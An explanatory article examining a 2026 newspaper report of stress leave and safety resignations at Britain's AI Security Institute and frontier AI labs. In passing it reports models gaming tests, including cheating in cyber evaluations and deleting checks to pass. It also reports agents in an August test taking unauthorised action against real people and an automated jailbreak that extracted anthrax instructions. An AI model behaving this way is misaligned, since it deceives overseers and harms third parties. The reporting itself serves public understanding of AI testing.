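# The September 2026 report of AI staff quitting and taking stress leave over safety fears

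## The organisations, the jobs and the terms

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported stress and burnout among staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The newspaper said some researchers had quit over the strain or over safety concerns. The story appeared amid wider anxiety about AI that autumn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions headlines about AI agents hacking governments, terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons, and calls to pause AI development altogether.

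### The companies and the jobs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are large commercial companies in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is Google's AI arm and is based in London. Few others can afford to compete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The report is a review of the science, written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

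The jobs follow from how these companies make a model. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people like and penalising ones they don't. They then add other parts, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful content. After releasing the model, they continue to monitor and update it.

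Pre-training researchers work on the first of those stages. They do one kind of capability research, the general name for work that makes models more able. Much post-training is capability research too, and Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements have increasingly come from there. Alignment researchers try to get a system to pursue what its makers and users intend. They often use the same post-training methods, so alignment and capability research overlap. For example, rewarding a model for answers that people prefer can make it both better behaved and easier to sell.

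Testers, often called evaluators in the industry, look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Policy staff deal with governments and help write a company's rules, including what it should do when a test goes badly. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents of this kind, called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Most such measures were voluntary.

The value of a safety resignation as evidence depends partly on the person's job. A pre-training researcher has seen how quickly new models improve, and by resigning stops contributing to that improvement. An alignment researcher has seen how well alignment methods work, but resigning leaves one fewer person working on them. A policy adviser may know exactly what the company promised ministers but may never have looked at a raw test result.

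### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. On 22 July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In August Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, replaced an interim director, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy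 officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By the end of November both men had the title of director, which they used in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute tests models but does not build them. According to its website, it tests leading systems before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and pays for outside research. Its research areas include how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well safety features prevent misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Some of its senior technical staff used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

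The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. That goodwill looked shaky within days of the newspaper's story, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. A tester there who finds something alarming can tell the company and ministers, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

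### Testing, alignment and recursive self-improvement

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Testers might ask the model to coach a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and have biologists judge how much the answers would help. In 2025, after such tests, several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release.

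The method has weaknesses that bear on how testers feel about their work. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so a clean result is less reassuring than it was. The AI Security Institute also wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If a model can do damage while its makers are developing it, a check just before release comes too late.

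Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to make a faulty program pass its checks, and the agent might delete the checks. That meets the literal request but doesn't fix the program, which is what the programmer wanted. Misuse is a different problem, in which a model does what a criminal wants. The institute treats alignment and misuse as separate subjects, and has another, control, which covers how people could oversee a system that is already somewhat misaligned.

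Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI doing a growing part of the work of building more capable AI. For example, a model might write the code and pick the experiments for its successor. If the successor is better at both tasks, the model after that may arrive sooner and be better at them still.

British officials use the term more strictly. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham, the prime minister, applies it to systems that could build themselves without human control. On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the institute's letter, which he had just received, to a committee of MPs; the MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In those parts, the directors state as fact that companies now use AI to build their next models, and say there is evidence that this is speeding up development.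 They call it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could ever do the job with no human involved. So a researcher who resigns over recursive self-improvement may be objecting to something already under way or to something that might never happen.

### Stress, burnout and moral injury

Stress is the everyday word for how people react, in mind and body, to demands they find hard to meet. It can last for an afternoon or for years, and many people under stress keep working normally.

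Burnout is narrower. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), defines it as a syndrome resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". It has three dimensions:

- a feeling of exhaustion or of having no energy left
- growing mental distance from the job, or negative and cynical feelings about it
- reduced effectiveness at work

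The WHO includes burnout in its International Classification of Diseases but does not class it as a medical condition. It is listed in a chapter on reasons other than illness for contacting health services. A newspaper report that staff are burnt out is therefore not a report of a diagnosis, and the term may mean anything from a bad month to all three of the WHO's dimensions of burnout.

The full definition, which the trade union Prospect reprinted in *World Health Organisation widens definition of burnout* (2019), also restricts the term to the context of work and rules out using it for experiences in other areas of life. Dread about where AI is taking the world is therefore not burnout on this definition, however bad it gets. But that dread is hard to separate from work for somebody whose job is to measure how dangerous a model is.

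Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. The idea comes from work with soldiers. A clear example at an AI company would be a researcher who believes a model is unsafe, helps release it anyway, and cannot come to terms with having done so. The researcher need not be overworked, and although a lighter workload might relieve exhaustion, it would not change the fact that they had helped release the model.

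### What it means to be signed off work

In Britain, being "signed off" means that a health professional has certified a person as unfit to work for a period. The certificate is called a fit note, formerly a sick note. *Getting a fit note or self-certifying*, guidance from the public employment advice body Acas, describes it as an official statement of a registered professional's medical opinion on a person's fitness for work. Doctors, nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists can issue one.

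An employee who is off sick for seven calendar days or less, including weekends, does not need a fit note and can self-certify by telling the employer. After that, the employer will usually ask for a note. A healthcare professional assesses whether the person's health affects their fitness for work and, according to the NHS's *7 days off sick or less*, can find that they are "not fit for work" or that they "may be fit for work", which comes with advice to take into account. Only "not fit for work" matches what people ordinarily mean by "signed off". The note has an end date, but the employee can go back earlier without seeing the professional again, according to the NHS's *Getting a fit note*.

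Being signed off means that someone outside the dispute, with professional duties, has judged that a health problem limits what the employee can do. Many employees who are miserable at work would not be signed off, because they are fit to work. Sick leave also differs from resignation, since a person on sick leave still has the job and may be back within weeks. A person who resigns may be in perfect health and may be leaving on principle, for more money, or for a rival. Adding the two groups together as staff driven out by AI safety fears would count some people who never left and others who were never ill.

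A fit note is also limited evidence of why someone is on leave. The official collection *Fit note* says that professionals use it to record the functional effects of a condition, so that patient and employer can consider ways back to work. A note that mentions stress does not show whether the stress came from a frightening test result, a bad manager or a divorce. Fit notes are British, and the rules for medical leave are different in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have most of their staff. "Stress leave" at those companies therefore need not involve the same procedure.

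### Three claims that are easy to run together

A story about AI researchers falling ill and quitting tends to lead readers to believe that the researchers are under strain, that fear of AI is causing it, and that the fear is justified. Any of these could be true without the others.

Sickness records, surveys and first-hand accounts can help show whether staff are under strain, but they mean little without a base rate, which is how often the same thing happens in a comparable group. Stress is common in demanding jobs of every kind. If five people in an office of two hundred were signed off with stress in a year, we would need to know the figure for similar offices before calling it a crisis.

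It is harder to establish whether fear of AI causes the strain, because people in these jobs also have the usual reasons to be worn out. Staff at the institute got a new parent department and a new director within about a month in the summer of 2026, shortly before the newspaper's story, and reorganisations are tiring in workplaces unrelated to AI too. Fear and workload can also make each other worse. A tester who thinks a model is dangerous may work weekends to finish examining it before release, and may not be able to say afterwards whether the fear or the work did the harm. People's own accounts of their reasons are probably the best evidence there will be, and they are stronger when they are named and fairly detailed.

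Whether the fear is justified depends on the models and the companies, not on anyone's health. The institute's directors stated the fear cautiously in their November letter. They believe, while remaining highly uncertain, that on the present course AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. The evidence for or against this is in test results, incidents and the conduct of companies. Insiders' opinions deserve some weight because they have worked with models that outsiders have not seen. Their distress suggests only that they are sincere, since people also make themselves ill over mistaken beliefs. Exhaustion doesn't discredit them either, because a burnt-out tester may still have measured a model's abilities correctly, and a colleague can repeat the test.

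## What the Financial Times reported, and on what sources

The Financial Times published its article, "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society", on Tuesday 22 September 2026. The reporter, Lucy Fisher, posted a public summary. The claims below come from that summary and from other outlets' accounts of the article.

Some retellings have later dates than the original report. The Electronic Times, a South Korean newspaper, dated its version 26 September. In that article, *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, Lee (이, 2026) dates the original to 22 September. The article's serial number begins with 23 September, so work on it probably started the day after the original appeared.

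### The claims and their sources

| Claim | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Several staff took sick leave or had counselling | AI Security Institute | Unnamed, possibly the same four people as in the next two rows |
| Morale is low | AI Security Institute | Four unnamed people with knowledge of the matter |
| The causes are tight testing schedules and alarm at AI's abilities and rollout | AI Security Institute | The same four people |
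| Staff have similar problems | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Staff who complained in public |
| Some researchers quit over the strain or over safety | The companies | The researchers' own departures |

In Fisher's summary, the sick leave and counselling concern staff at the AI Security Institute, not the companies. Lee writes that several staff there took leave for mental difficulties or had professional counselling. Many employers offer counselling as a routine benefit, and someone who sees a counsellor may keep working full time, so most of those staff could have taken no leave at all.

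The four people gave two kinds of cause for the strain. The first is workload, and Lee attributes the strain partly to intense rounds of testing as next-generation models near launch. The second is closer to fear, as the technology is spreading faster than people expected and its abilities are rising sharply. Fisher doesn't weigh the two causes against each other in the summary.

Fisher and Lee also differ slightly on what the four people were explaining. Fisher says it was low morale at the institute. Lee says it was the trouble of the particular staff who took leave or had counselling, which is a stronger claim. Low morale in a team is not an illness, and one member's sick leave may have nothing to do with the mood of the rest. Fisher reported the story, so her more limited version is safer to rely on.

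On the companies, Fisher's summary refers instead to staff who "publicly complained of similar issues" and to researchers who quit. It does not say that anyone at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind went on sick leave.

Anyone can look up public complaints, but the prominent ones from the months before the article are mainly about danger, not health. Jacob Coxon, who had announced his resignation from Anthropic two weeks earlier, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Fortune (2026) reported. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind and Joe Benton left Anthropic a few days after that, and Liu (刘, 2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, also gives safety reasons for their departures. Both men went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which would be a surprising move for someone worn out by thinking about dangerous models.

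Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes an older statement that comes closest to expressing distress. Hieu Pham, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in February, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." He was describing a feeling about AI, not complaining of burnout. Fisher may have had other people in mind. If the claim rests on statements like these, though, they are good evidence that some company staff were afraid of the technology but weak evidence that they were unwell.

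### What four unnamed people can and cannot establish

Four sources is a respectable number for a story about the internal affairs of a small organisation. The Financial Times knows who they are, though its readers don't, and can judge how each would know what they claim. It also risks a public correction from the government if the basic facts are wrong. So it is likely that some staff at the institute did take leave or have counselling, and that morale was low in at least part of it.

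Readers can't tell how much more the evidence shows without knowing how close the four sources were to the events and whether their accounts were independent. Someone "with knowledge of the matter" could be a tester describing their own team, or an official elsewhere in government who heard about the problem in a meeting. If all four heard the same story from one colleague, they amount to a single source. Contented employees also seldom contact reporters to say so, and four people could be worried even if most of the institute's staff are fine.

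Some of the four sources may have wanted something, such as more time for tests, more staff or tougher rules for companies, but that wouldn't make them wrong. Their anonymity isn't suspicious in itself either, since civil servants generally aren't free to brief the press and decent people are careful about discussing a colleague's health.

The four are more reliable about the schedule than about why anyone became ill. Anybody on a testing team knows whether they had three weeks or three days with a model, but it is much harder for them to know why a colleague is on leave. The colleague may have told them, or they may be guessing from what they find hard about the job.

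A signed account of the same workplace gives a different impression. In *Reflections on AISI*, a departing research director who had come from DeepMind calls the institute "my favourite job to date" and gives family reasons for leaving. This doesn't refute the four people's accounts, since a director's working life may be quite unlike a junior tester's and farewell posts tend to be kind. The director started in April 2024 and was looking back on about two years there, so the post probably predates the summer of 2026 and any change in morale then. But readers know who wrote it and can take that person's position into account, which they can't do with the newspaper's sources.

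### What is missing

Fisher's summary does not include the number of staff who took leave or had counselling, or the length of the leave. "Several" might mean three people or fifteen, and the leave might have lasted a week or six months.

Knowing the dates of the absences would help identify their cause. If the absences clustered around major model launches, that would suggest the cause was the testing schedule or what the tests found. If they began after the July reorganisation, that could plausibly be the cause. If they were spread thinly over two years, there might be no unusual pattern to explain.

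The Financial Times gives no diagnoses either, and for individuals it shouldn't. An employer could publish the number of absences it recorded under mental ill health without naming anyone, although in a small organisation colleagues might still work out who was meant. Without such a count, "mental toll" could mean anything from poor sleep to a serious depressive illness.

The claims also include no comparison with earlier years, so they do not establish that the problem was growing. Even complete records might not settle this, because the institute is so new that it has only two or three years to compare, and the first was its start-up period.

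### How the claims ran together

The merging starts with the newspaper's own headline, which uses "AI staff" for both the government's testers and the companies' researchers, though the evidence about each is quite different. The headline also gives "fears of threat to society" as the cause and leaves out the testing schedules, which the four people also mentioned. Some of this is unavoidable in a headline of a dozen words.

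The Korean headline goes much further. It translates roughly as "'Are we making a monster?' AI developers taking sick leave and quitting one after another." In Lee's text, the people on leave are the institute's staff, not developers. "One after another" suggests a steady stream, which "several" barely supports. By listing sick leave and resignations together, the headline also makes them look like two stages of a single breakdown among the people who build AI.

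A longer version of the headline appears when someone shares the article on social media. It is a question about how heavy the burden of "AI risk" must be for this to happen, which presupposes that the burden is the cause.

Lee's text is more careful than either headline. Lee places the leave and the counselling at the institute, attributes the explanation to four people, and uses a general Korean word for leave of absence, while the headline uses the word for sick leave.

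The timing probably made the confusion worse. Liu's article of 14 September had already presented the departures of Coxon, Engels and Benton as a trend of the people closest to frontier models moving from large companies to independent safety organisations. Readers could easily connect those resignations with the reports of sick leave a week later, and conclude that company researchers were quitting because they had fallen ill. A fairer summary would be that several people at Britain's AI testing body reportedly took leave or had counselling, and that some company researchers resigned, with the best-known of them citing safety.

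### Official replies

No public reply to the article has been found from the institute, the Cabinet Office, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The article itself may include a comment from one or more of them, since reporters normally ask for one before publishing.

The silence is weak evidence. Employers rarely discuss their staff's health, and a detailed answer from a small organisation could expose the people concerned. But if nobody at the institute had taken leave, it could easily have said so without harming anyone's privacy, so the lack of a denial slightly favours the basic claim. The companies had less to deny, because the claim about them rested on their own staff's public statements.

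## What is known about work at the AI Security Institute

The four people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed low morale at the institute on tight testing schedules and alarm at what AI can do. Public documents can't show whether anyone fell ill, but on the whole they indicate that the job involves both. They also show other leadership changes besides the new director in August.

### Staff, money and pay

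A New York Times reporter visited the institute in May 2026 and put its workforce at roughly 100, in an article that The Star reprinted. In June the AI Security Institute said on its website that it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Narayan (2026) also counted over a hundred technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister on 12 October. The total is therefore probably somewhat above the newspaper's figure.

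In May 2024 the technical team had just passed 30 researchers, so well over half of the technical staff in 2026 had probably worked there for about two years or less. In an organisation this small, colleagues would notice if several people went on leave, and few others could take over a specialist's tests.

The institute is well funded compared with similar bodies. In June its website listed its funding as £66 million a year, and the New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period or the share for staff. Extra money can pay for computing within weeks, but finding experienced testers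 takes longer.

Pay is high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty". The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead*, a job advert from the summer of 2026, offered £125,000 to £135,000 for running a research team, with new entrants expected to start at the bottom of that range.

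People who give up that much money probably took the dangers of AI seriously before they arrived, so if fear is straining them, it need not come from anything they saw in a test. A tour of duty is also temporary, so a tester who leaves after two years for a company job may have planned to do so from the start.

The New York Times called recruitment a challenge for the institute, but on 23 November the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, showed no open technical roles. An employer very short of testers would normally advertise, so this is some evidence against an acute shortage, though not strong evidence. The institute can also hire from reserve lists, and in July it was inviting researchers and engineers to register their interest in its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. Managers may also have been waiting for the new funding.

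Hiring is slow because applicants for technical jobs go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and some posts require security vetting. A team overstretched in September could easily have waited until the new year for new staff.

The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate or a staff survey of its own. Its careers page lists at least 25 days' annual leave, hybrid working and a generous pension, but an employer can offer these benefits and still overwork staff before a launch.

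### What happens in a test

The institute's pre-deployment tests depend on companies choosing to give it access to their models, and in the early days some did not. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee had found the institute unable to access some developers' models.

Access later improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not say how long before release the institute had access. The institute's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models, so they have to study each new one from the outside.

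Testers then try to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The New York Times reporter watched a test of safeguards in an Edwardian government building by Parliament Square. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients for weaponized anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually the chatbot produced a detailed list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions for making the mixture at home. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

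Once a chatbot gives an answer, biologists still have to judge it, since a chatbot can produce a confident recipe that doesn't work. The chemical and biological team also studies specialised tools. In October the AI Security Institute published work on whether removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models makes them safer, and on whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information.

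The cyber team gives AI models two main kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a long attack on a simulated network, with each step depending on earlier ones. One of the institute's ranges imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

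Someone also has to go through the record of what a model did in these exercises before trusting its score, because in July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Most details of how long this work takes are secret. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the red team, and his colleagues took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking tips from it. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but the testers had access before the announcement and may have had much longer than six days. Neither figure is a deadline, so the claim that schedules are tight still depends on the newspaper's four sources. The claim is plausible because the company chooses the launch date, and a pre-deployment test is much less useful if the results arrive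 after launch.

The company is among the first to receive the results. Davies said companies try to fix the problems, report back and "actually strengthen their system with us". Narayan told Parliament in March that the institute also recommends ways to reduce risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies.

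The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and the company assess a model differently. A year earlier, the government had shown little interest in changing this arrangement. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach leaves most of the work to existing industry regulators, who deal with a model once someone is using it.

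### Whether the workload grew

The institute doesn't publish a list of every model it tests. As of 26 October 2026, its blog had named seven models it tested that year, and the minister's statement to the Lords adds an eighth, Fable.

| Model | When in 2026 | What the institute did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Cyber tests |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April or early May | Cyber tests |
| Fable | By mid-June | Checks for risks before release |
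| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | Cyber tests, compared with closed models |
| Kimi K3 | Late July | Cyber tests, jointly with CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | By August | Cyber testing, which led to the institute's August incident |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late September | Simulations to see whether it would make unauthorised attacks |

Most of these are publication dates, and the testing came earlier. In all of 2025, the blog's headlines and summaries named only three models under test, all from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. By this count, the number of models has more than doubled since 2025.

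The count is a poor measure of workload, though, because it partly depends on which models the institute chose to name. Google's Gemini isn't named in either year, yet the New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in it. In March the blog also described tests of seven language models without naming them in the summary.

Results appeared on the blog at uneven intervals. The Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 results came out between one and four weeks apart. The blog then covered no other newly named model until July, when results for three open models appeared within about two weeks. GPT-6 Astra followed two months later. If the testing was as uneven as the publishing, staff faced bursts of intense work, which fits Lee's account of strain around launches. The GPT-6 Astra results appeared six days after the Financial Times story, so some staff were probably working on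 them while the newspaper was talking to its sources.

The institute also published more blog posts overall, about 40 between January and late October 2026 compared with fewer than 25 in the same months of 2025. Some announced partnerships or software and took testers little time. Staff numbers may have risen too, in which case the work per person could have stayed level.

Each test now seems to need more work, which is better evidence of a growing load. The institute found that the usual limits on computing power made AI agents look less capable than they were, so a fair test has to run for longer or cost more. It also found that the length of cyber task a model can finish alone was doubling every few months, so exercises soon become too easy and somebody has to build harder ones. Checking for cheating adds more work. The institute has also built software that stops a test once the result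 is clear enough, and another tool that helps testers follow what an agent did. These should save some labour, but probably not enough to offset the extra work.

The August incident, in which AI agents in a cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, gave the institute more work. It had to investigate, disclose what had happened and tighten the security of its own testing. On 1 October it reported on the changes made so far and the work that remained. Between late July and late September it published only two posts, one of which was the incident report. The incident may have taken up a good deal of staff time, or people may have been on holiday.

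### How the job could wear people down

No public evidence connects any of these conditions to a particular person's illness, so their effect on staff is a matter of inference.

Short deadlines cause long hours and cancelled weekends. A safety tester who runs out of time also can't be sure whether the model is harmless or they failed to ask the right question. The anthrax chatbot refused at first and complied only after thousands of attempts, so a tester who had stopped sooner would have recorded a pass. A conscientious tester might keep worrying about having missed something after the model's release.

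Secrecy could make the worry harder to deal with. Team leaders need security clearance, and much of the institute's research is never published. Someone who has had an alarming week may be unable to explain it to a partner or friend, and only a few colleagues may be allowed to hear the details. Going public would also be risky, since the committee of MPs listed weak whistleblower protection among the gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. But people in intelligence agencies and defence laboratories work under similar restrictions, and some of the institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies and would be used to them.

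The subject matter is often grim. Besides biological weapons and cyberattacks, the institute has worked on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, although its staff don't necessarily have to look at such images. Many testers probably spend an ordinary day absorbed in technical problems. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Davies told the New York Times, and nothing he said suggested distress. But employers choose which staff a visiting reporter meets, and Davies was talking about a test that had worked.

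Lack of power over the outcome seems the most likely of these conditions to turn ordinary concern into something worse. On its careers page, the institute asks for people who "take responsibility" and look for a way around when they are blocked, and it promises them direct influence on how the world governs and deploys frontier AI. Such people may find it especially hard to report a serious danger and then watch the company decide what to do about it. A tester who believed that the decision was wrong, and that they had helped make it look acceptable, could experience something closer to moral injury than to burnout.

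How often this happens is unknown. Companies fix some of what the testers find, and a tester whose discovery leads to a repair has more influence than most civil servants. The frustration may also be more about the pace of the whole field than about individual models. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, told the New York Times in May that what "keeps me up at night" was the speed of the technology compared with that of governments. Her remark shows that the worry the four sources described existed at the top of the institute four months before the story, though people use that phrase loosely and it isn't evidence that she was losing sleep.

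### A change of leaders

On 23 September, the day after the Financial Times published its article, the government announced that Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She would leave her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

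There is no good reason to connect the announcement with the article, despite their timing. Two government posts and a fellowship must have taken more than a day to arrange, so the announcement was very unlikely to be a reaction to the article. "Personal circumstances" could mean almost anything, and Leung was staying on in a smaller role, so counting her among the staff who took leave or quit over safety would be a guess about her private life.

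Leung's move matters more for its effect on the people who worked for her. She had been chief technology officer since 2024 and had helped build up the institute's research. The institute listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist in June, but in November its careers page listed him as a former chief scientist. The interim director was also replaced in August, so the institute changed its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist in about five months.

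A departure could lower morale if staff lose the person who protected their time or argued for their findings. But Leung's and Irving's departures can't explain much of the newspaper's account, because Leung left her full-time job after the article was published and the date of Irving's departure is unclear.

The institute showed at least one sign of trouble with routine business that summer. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the new director on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a July request from MPs for a meeting. The date it then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Overworked managers might explain the delay, but so might the institute's move between departments and its change of director.

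### The autumn debate and the directors' letter

By then MPs were already questioning the system the institute works in. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked on 23 October whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

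If the institute became a regulator with the power to block a release, companies might volunteer less, and many of them are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The November committee still called for legal powers over access and deployment. The MPs also wrote that the institute's access to talent "must be protected and strengthened". This concerns the supply of experts rather than their health, but it is the closest their summary comes to the subject of the newspaper's story.

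Ministers gave the institute more to do. In his October speech, Narayan announced a significant role for it in shaping technical standards, and it published its first proposals that afternoon. New money followed twelve days later, but existing staff presumably have to do the extra work until new people arrive.

On 29 November the directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote their four-page letter to the prime minister, which the government published the next day. The two passages that Burnham read to MPs, as Byrne transcribed them, are about the technology and do not mention staffing, workload or morale. They support the newspaper's report of alarm at AI's abilities, since the directors expressed a cautious version of it under their own names. They do not show whether that alarm, or the testing schedule, was making anyone ill.

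The letter is also some evidence that the testers have influence. Burnham told MPs that his statement that day had come partly from the institute. One of the principles in it was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. That would be a stronger version of the testers' job.

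## Resignation statements before September 2026

The Financial Times story mentioned researchers who had quit AI companies over stress or safety concerns. Many people who left those companies before September 2026 gave their reasons under their own names, so readers can check whether their accounts later changed and where they went next.

Signed statements also have limits, because they contain only the reasons their authors chose to publish. Authors have reason to be polite if they want another job in the industry, or harsh if they are founding a rival company or a campaign. People who leave without making a statement are missing. So these statements can show that some researchers left over safety, but not what share of leavers did.

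### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The Decoder describes them as safety researchers who left over the attitude of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman has since said his "vibes" fit poorly with much traditional AI safety work.

OpenAI's public announcement, a blog post of 29 December 2020, gave no hint of a quarrel. It said the group was planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei was blunter in his private notes, writing "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman. That profile came out more than five years after Amodei left, so a bland public farewell is poor evidence that somebody left without a serious disagreement.

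Anthropic also benefits from the safety explanation because, as PBS notes, it has long pitched itself as more responsible than its rivals. Its founders left OpenAI over safety but kept building powerful models, and the company they created became OpenAI's biggest competitor.

### The departures of 2023 and 2024

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026). He was 75 and also said he was getting too old for technical work.

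A year later OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. One was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Fortune says he resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. In his announcement, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. The disputes may well have been the real reason, but the evidence for that comes from reporters and colleagues.

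The other leader, Jan Leike, gave his reasons directly in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is unusually good evidence because he ran the team and knew what computing power it had, and OpenAI could have contradicted him with figures. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar research. The move suggests that he meant what he said about the work, although it also made him an employee of a rival.

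Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left that April. The blog post *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo's complaint is harder to check than Leike's because it concerns how the company would behave in a situation that had not yet arisen. The post lists his colleague Cullen O'Keefe alongside him but attributes the quoted reason only to Kokotajlo.

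That August, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He knew many of these people, so his estimate has some value, but it includes everyone who left, whatever their reasons.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic the same month, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on research. He said a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. A tally of safety staff who left OpenAI for Anthropic would include both Schulman and Leike, though they gave nearly opposite accounts of OpenAI.

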